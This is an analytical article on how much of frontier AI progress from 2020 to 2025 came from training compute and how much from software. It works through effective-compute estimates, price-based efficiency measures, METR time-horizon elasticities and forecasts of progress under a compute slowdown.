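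A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this predictability is partly limited to maths. The researchers trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Curves fitted to early training accurately predicted maths scores at up to twice the compute, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

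Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or makes a model use its existing skills more often. They let each model try every problem up to 1,024 times. After training, the models usually solved more maths problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. This suggests that much of the improvement came from choosing good approaches more often. There were some exceptions. On BoxNet, a planning task, training raised Qwen's success from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

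### When reinforcement learning compute is missing from C

If an analyst leaves reinforcement learning compute out of C, its effect is counted in A. For example, a developer's first model might use 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and 1 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. A year later, the developer's second model might use the same amount for pretraining but 1 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, and have a capability that corresponds to six times as much effective compute.

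An analyst who counts only pretraining sees no growth in C and concludes that software improved sixfold. Counting everything, C grew from 1.01 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.98-fold, so the gain from software was

6 / 1.98 ≈ 3.0

On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 38% of the growth rather than nothing.

The error from leaving out reinforcement learning depends on how fast its compute grows relative to pretraining. If it had stayed at 1% of pretraining, leaving it out would have changed neither growth rate. If it started equal to pretraining and grew tenfold in a year while pretraining stayed the same, total compute would rise 5.5-fold, but an analyst who counted only pretraining would record no growth. The effect on Ho and Berg's estimate is much smaller. They believe the reasoning models they studied took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they came from, so counting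 the extra compute would reduce a tenfold gain to no less than about 8.3-fold.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Developers can often reach the same score with a smaller training run if the model uses more compute on each answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that ten times as much inference compute has the same effect as ten to a hundred times as much training compute. Developers can also train a model for longer so that it needs less compute for each answer.

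Davidson and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022. They found that a version with about 300 million parameters, choosing from a million attempts at each problem, outperformed a version with about 9 billion parameters choosing from a thousand, even though the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller model made 1,000 times as many attempts, each with about a thirtieth of the compute, so it used roughly 33 times as much inference compute in total.

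Training a smaller model and spending more compute on each answer saves compute overall only if usage is low enough. Suppose a large model takes 100 units of compute to train and a small one takes 10, but the small one needs ten times as much compute for each answer. If answering everyone's questions takes 1 unit with the large model, it takes 10 with the small one, and the totals including training are 101 and 20. If it takes 100 units with the large model, it takes 1,000 with the small one, and the totals are 200 and 1,010. The totals are equal when the large model's answers take 10 units.

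A benchmark has at most a few thousand questions, so a developer can afford a lot of reasoning on each one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The formula E = A × C has no term for compute used to answer questions, so researchers who use it will attribute a higher score from longer reasoning to better software. To estimate how much software reduced the need for training compute, they have to compare models that use similar amounts of compute per answer.

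### Why falling prices are only partly evidence of training efficiency

The price of a given test score has fallen quickly, which looks like further evidence of software progress. A second team led by Gundlach measured how quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest available price per token. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

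ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(Y/(1 − Y)) + β₂t

where Y is the share of correct answers and t the time in years. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price changes at a fixed score. For GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, which means that the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. On the mock AIME the factor was 11.7. On SWE-bench Verified it was 4.7, but with only 13 data points, the 90% interval includes rising prices.

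Some of this fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference from the overall rates to competition. They then divided by 1.43 for the yearly improvement in hardware, which left about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. For AIME, the whole calculation is

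11.7 ≈ 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (everything else)

The threefold remainder depends on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. Across all open-weight models, rather than only those with the best combinations of score and price, the GPQA price fell 1.2-fold a year. Hardware improved by more than that, so none of the fall is left to attribute to software progress. They suggest that the makers of the other models had different aims, such as speed or skills outside the test.

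The remainder is close to the usual threefold estimate for pretraining, but it measures the cost of running a model rather than training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the two as agreeing and gives the price-based figure half the weight in its combined estimate. But the price-based figure still includes savings from distillation and from training small models for longer than makes the best use of training compute. By the rule of thumb above, a developer might use ten to a hundred times as much training compute to make each answer ten times cheaper. The price of reaching a given score would then fall tenfold, even though reaching it took more training compute.

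While the price of a fixed score fell, the price of the best available score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger or reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the benchmark. Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, the adjustment roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA, from 1.30 to 0.68 units a year on the scale ln(Y/(1 − Y)), where Y is the score. The adjustment made less difference on AIME, where the rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench, from 1.1 to 0.89. They suggest that reinforcement learning did more for maths and coding, since it can improve answers without making them more expensive.

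The halving on GPQA is less certain than it looks, because adjusting for cost did not change the rate of improvement when the team used only the seven models that had set a new record.

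## How much of the gain came from compute and how much from software

On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs account for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute from 2020 to 2025, depending on which estimate of software progress is right. This range probably understates how much of the growth depended on compute, because companies also needed compute for the experiments that led to better software.

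### Five years of growth

Training compute for frontier language models grew 5× a year, or 3.5 orders of magnitude in five years. The table combines this with four estimates of software progress.

| Software progress per year | Basis of the estimate | Software gain in five years | Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude | Log share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | Controlled training runs, without better data or post-training | 41-fold | 130,000-fold | 5.1 | 68% |
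| 3× | Loss of published models up to 2023 | 243-fold | 760,000-fold | 5.9 | 59% |
| 6× | Capability scores, 2023–2025 | 7,800-fold | 24 million-fold | 7.4 | 47% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's overall judgement in early 2026 | 100,000-fold | 310 million-fold | 8.5 | 41% |

The highest total is about 2,400 times the lowest, entirely because of the software rate. The uncertainty in compute growth matters much less. If software grew 3× a year, compute's share would be 56% with compute growing 4× a year and 62% with compute growing 6×. Across Ho's interval for software growth, 2× to 50× a year, compute's share falls from 70% to 29%.

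The four rates also measure different things and cover different years. The 6× rate comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and applying it to the whole period assumes that software improved just as fast in 2020. If software improved 3× a year for the first three years and 6× a year for the last two, effective compute grew by 6.5 orders of magnitude, and compute's share was 54%.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective compute grows 10× a year, or five orders of magnitude in five years. The estimate is the product of three annual factors, rounded down from 11.25×: 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for larger investments in hardware and 3× for better algorithms. The report credits a 2024 work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with multiplying the factors into a single growth rate.

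This is slightly below the lowest total in the table, even though the software rate is 3×, because compute grows more slowly, at 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75× a year. Software accounts for 45% of the unrounded total on a log scale. Genewein and colleagues describe their rate as conservative and also mention the 6× estimate for software, which would double the total to 22.5× a year.

### Working backwards from the time horizon

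These totals start from the inputs to AI models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the results and ask how much software progress they imply. Their measure of results is METR's 50% time horizon, and they assume that it depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the horizon in minutes, C the training compute and A the software multiplier. F can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and following the change over time gives

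growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If ε is known, the rate of software progress is whatever makes the two sides equal:

growth of A = (growth of Y) / ε − growth of C

To measure ε, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in software, so they chose two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred horizons for the Qwen models from other benchmarks. Across the 30 data points, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

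The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, according to Hoffmann's scaling law. The fit improved to 95%, with a slope of 0.454.

A tenfold rise in effective compute then lengthens the horizon by a factor of 10^0.454, or about 2.8. Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

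A simplified version of their calculation shows where the software rate comes from. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in logarithms. If compute grows fourfold a year, its logarithm rises by 1.39, so

growth of A = 1.19/0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23

which is 3.4× a year. Using all the non-Chinese models with both a horizon and a compute estimate, the researchers got 1.265, or 3.5× a year. The 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37×. Unlike the older threefold estimate, this one includes gains from post-training.

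*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, turns this rate into a share. With training compute growing 4.5× a year, software's part of the growth is

1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46

or 46%, with a range of 31–71%. As a check, Tadepalli divides the yearly rise in the capability scores of Ho and colleagues into 0.30 units from software and 0.27 from compute, which gives software 52%. Replacing the horizon-based rate with the older estimate from loss gives 40%. The agreement is weaker than it looks, since the 40% and the 46% both assume the same growth in compute.

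The horizon grew nearly 2,000-fold in the five and a half years from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, if GPT-3's was about ten seconds. At the same slope of 0.454, this requires effective compute to have grown about 19 million-fold, or 7.3 orders of magnitude. Training compute growing 5× a year accounts for 3.8 of those orders of magnitude. The other 3.4 imply software progress of about 4.2× a year, which gives compute a log share of 53%. This estimate lies between the 3× and 6× rows of the table, but it depends on extending a slope measured on two families of 2024 models to the whole period.

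### What else the residual contains

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most estimates of software progress are residuals, like the Solow residual that economists use to measure technological progress. Economists calculate it by subtracting the growth due to labour and capital from the growth in output, and they attribute the remainder to better technology. A residual includes every unmeasured source of improvement and every error in the measured quantities.

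Converting a horizon to effective compute magnifies any error in the horizon. The conversion divides the change in the horizon's logarithm by 0.454, so a factor of two in the horizon becomes a factor of 4.6 in effective compute. METR's March 2026 correction, which shortened some recent models' horizons by up to 20%, lowers the implied effective compute of those models by a factor of up to 1.6.

The slope matters just as much. In the simplified calculation above, an elasticity of 0.40 would raise software progress from 3.4× to 4.9× a year, and one of 0.50 would lower it to 2.7×. The slope was measured on two model families, neither of which consists of reasoning models, and Whitfill and colleagues warn against assuming that it holds for other families.

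The choice of years can change the answer more than either of these. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. With compute growing 4.5× a year, the formula gives software progress of about 16× a year. Since 2024 the doubling time has been 89 days, which gives more than 100× a year. That is hard to believe, even if software did improve faster then. The residual for those years includes the effects of longer reasoning, unrecorded reinforcement learning compute and any tuning to the kind of task METR uses. Reasoning models may also gain more from each increase in effective compute than the models used to measure the slope.

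This creates a mismatch in Tadepalli's calculation, which applies the 46% share from the long-run trend to the faster growth of the horizon since 2023. With the same elasticity and compute growth, software's share of that faster growth would be about 65%. This is still within his range, and his main results hardly depend on the share.

If software progress is estimated as the gain that compute doesn't explain, the result depends heavily on the assumed effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of ln C, or 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute. The best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that slope, effective compute grew tenfold a year, so if training compute grew 5× a year, software contributed only 2× a year.

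But the 6.5 comes from a regression across many models, which attributes some of software's effect to compute. Comparing models within the LLaMA families, as Ho and colleagues did, gives a slope of roughly 3.9 points on the same scale. At that slope, a rise of 15 points a year in the index implies that effective compute grew about 48-fold a year and software about tenfold. Both calculations use the same scores and the same growth in compute.

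Multiplying A by C may also be the wrong formula. Controlled experiments suggest that some methods save more compute in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. Suppose A is far above T and never changes. A tenfold increase in compute then raises capability a hundredfold. An analyst who divides capability by compute will conclude that algorithms became ten times better, although nobody has invented anything.

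### A study that credits scale with 80–90%

A much larger share for compute appears in the work of three MIT researchers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, conclude that 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from training compute. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. Each model had a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, which they adjusted for guessing. They fitted

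ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, where y is the adjusted score. The period term measures what all developers gained over time, and the developer term measures how much better one company's models are than those of small developers with the same compute. The last term is the part of an individual model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

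Dividing a term by 0.789 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The term for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, so the shared gain since the first period is

10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

The first period ran from October 2022 to September 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is about 3.5× a year. Whitfill and colleagues found the same rate from time horizons.

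The agreement is partly luck, since the standard error of the period term alone is consistent with a gain of about 4-fold to 16-fold. Nearly all of the estimated gain also appears between the first and second periods, with no further gain by the third.

Unlike most statistics on published models, the study includes developer terms that remove steady differences in skill between companies, which can otherwise bias the estimated effect of compute. However, the sample is less varied than its size suggests because most of the entries are modified versions of other models, and 770 of them derive from only 211 base models.

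The researchers report several kinds of share, which measure different things. One is compute's share of the variation in scores, which is 32% across all 809 models and 45% among those from major developers. Shared progress explains only 3–10%, depending on the sample. These shares describe differences between models in the collection, where those at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. A method that everybody adopted would explain little of the variation among models released in the same period, even if it improved all of them greatly.

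The 80–90% is a share of the score's level. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. These shares depend on the amount of compute at which the count starts. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but give 62% and 84% if it starts at 10²¹ FLOP.

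Only the change between the two models shows what drove the improvement. Log-odds rose by 2.5 between them. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the developers 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3. Compute accounts for more than the whole increase because GPT-4.5 did worse than its recorded compute and its developer's other models would predict.

### The 5,000-fold increase in compute

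Compute rose 5,000-fold between the two models, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, and shared software progress added another 0.9. Software's share of the total gain on a log scale is therefore only 19%, compared with the earlier figure of 46%.

Most of the difference comes from the estimated 5,000-fold increase in training compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which was released nineteen months later. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷. For large closed models they relied on LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates of model size and training data, and they acknowledge that its figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about 19 times lower.

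Llama 2 is also too low a starting point for measuring growth at the frontier. Four months before Meta released it, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model trained with about 26 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew only tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

At the usual rate of 4.5× a year, compute would have grown about 11-fold in the 1.6 years between the periods. With the 7.5-fold software gain, software's log share would be 45%, almost exactly the figure derived from time horizons. The studies report similar software gains but different amounts of compute growth.

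Epoch AI's figure would also explain most of the strange negative model term for GPT-4.5. If the model used 19 times less compute, the contribution of scale falls from 2.9 to 1.9, and the model term rises from −1.3 to −0.3. This calculation uses the published slope, and a full correction would require refitting the regression.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI figures. The best late model is then DeepSeek-V3, at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, and compute still contributes more than shared progress, 1.5 against 0.7. But that FLOP figure matches the formula 6 × N × D applied to all 671 billion of the model's parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and reduces compute's contribution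 to about 0.5. The published total for this comparison, 2.5, also differs from both the sum of its parts, 1.2, and the change in the scores, 1.8.

The slope may be too steep for the frontier as well. When the researchers fitted only the larger models from major developers, the slope fell from 0.789 to 0.467, while the term for the last period rose to 0.799. These values imply a shared software gain of about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 61 models, but those are the models most relevant to the frontier. At this slope, the 5,000-fold rise in compute would account for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

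Two other results suggest that software played a larger role on some tasks. On hard competition maths, the shared gain was 11-fold. When the team added ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, to the main data, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

### Doing old tasks cheaply and doing new ones

Software matters more for reproducing an old result than for setting a record. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach an adjusted score of 15%. The compute required fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The drop in compute lowered the log-odds by 1.4, but software offset this, with shared progress adding 0.7 and the developer term 0.8.

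However, the 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model from which Minitron 4B was made. Nvidia removed parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and trained what was left on the original model's outputs. The original had been trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times the compute used to train Flan-UL2.

Tadepalli makes a similar distinction in his model of AI research. "Efficiency" is the amount of work that AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and "capability" is the share of tasks it can do. His model uses inference compute because he wants to know how much research a fixed stock of chips can do.

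The distinction matters because cheap copies of a weak model cannot always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that standard models treat quantity and quality as interchangeable. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Effective compute has the same weakness when analysts use reductions in the compute needed for old tasks to describe progress on new ones.

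He estimates efficiency progress at 2.5× a year, a weighted average of four published estimates. He estimates capability progress from the time horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks. If the hours of work decrease with task length as they do in METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. He then multiplies the growth of the horizon by 46% to exclude the part due to training compute.

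If a model starts to write better code for the same cost, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency because the task is the same, though most people would call the model more capable. He also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, which METR's results contradict.

In the price data from Gundlach and colleagues, reaching a fixed score became cheaper while reaching a record score became more expensive, which suggests why the two kinds of progress need separate accounts. A company could have used better software to do old tasks for less money, but companies at the frontier mostly combined it with more compute to do new tasks.

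### Compute also pays for better software

A log share treats compute and software as separate causes. In practice, developers find better software by running experiments, and experiments take compute. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much additional experiments speed up progress. The constant β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives

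growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If λ times the growth rate of E exceeds β times the growth rate of A, the growth rate of A rises. As A grows, further improvements become harder, so the rate levels off when the two products are equal. The logarithm of software then grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of experimental compute. The researchers expect most of this adjustment to take only months while compute is growing quickly.

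If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth becomes

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The paper cites an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at 0.95. Training compute then accounts for 1/1.95, or 51%, of the growth in log terms, and software for the other 49%. But all of the progress in this model depends on compute, so halving the growth of compute would also slow software and halve the growth of the entire horizon.

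That conclusion assumes that researchers' time never limits progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, give them two-thirds of the weight in finding improvements, and assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because slower growth in training compute still directly slows the horizon's growth.

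The historical record cannot confirm the assumption. The researchers show that OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both rose along roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale between 2018 and 2025. But the number of researchers also grew quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. When several inputs rise together, the trend does not show which one limited progress. An attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each.

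The assumption that compute for experiments grew as fast as compute for training runs is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose 80% from 2024 to 2025. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute, compute rose about 2.5-fold, half the 5× annual trend for the largest training runs. With λ/β at 0.95, software would improve 2.4× a year instead of 4.6×. However, one year of estimated spending is weak evidence for a growth rate.

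Other evidence also suggests that good software needs compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by the Chicago team that trained small copies of GPT-2, reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues measured scale-dependent gains, which also make software progress depend on compute in ways that a log share does not capture.

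Better software also leads to more compute, because more useful models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and report that AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year. The effect is hard to measure because companies have paid for most of their spending with outside investment based on expected progress. Compute would probably have grown less after 2022 if better post-training had not made language models popular products.

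### If compute grows more slowly

If growth in compute slows, researchers could see how far software can advance without that growth. Whitfill and colleagues projected compute from OpenAI's reported spending plans up to 2030, assuming that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In their projection, compute grows at roughly its past pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. After 2030, they assume it keeps growing at the rate for the final year of the plans.

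In their forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one month of work in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach the easier ones before growth slows.

The result is sensitive to the shape of F. The Llama and Qwen data gave weak signs that each increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

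Progress has already outpaced the forecast's dates. Even without a slowdown, the seven-month trend put a one-week horizon around 2028, but METR's 2026 study with longer tasks estimates that the best models are already at about a work week. This result weakens the assumption of steady horizon growth, which the forecast uses to derive its rate. It doesn't refute the claim that slower compute growth would slow progress, because nobody outside the companies knows how fast training compute grew in 2026.

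AI systems might also take over enough of the research to keep progress accelerating while compute and staff stay fixed. Tadepalli finds that this happens in 49% of his simulations, which draw each uncertain input from a range of published values. He warns against reading that figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result with a different calculation. They assume that software improves threefold a year and research inputs grow at the same rate. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude, during a period in which Claude models gained about 16 points. That is only 9% a point, and the researchers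 think the reported speed-up is too high. But if software improves tenfold a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the reported gain would exceed.

These forecasts also differ in how they treat experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, experimental compute is the only limit on software progress, so software cannot accelerate by itself. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out but acknowledges it could be one of the biggest obstacles to such an acceleration.
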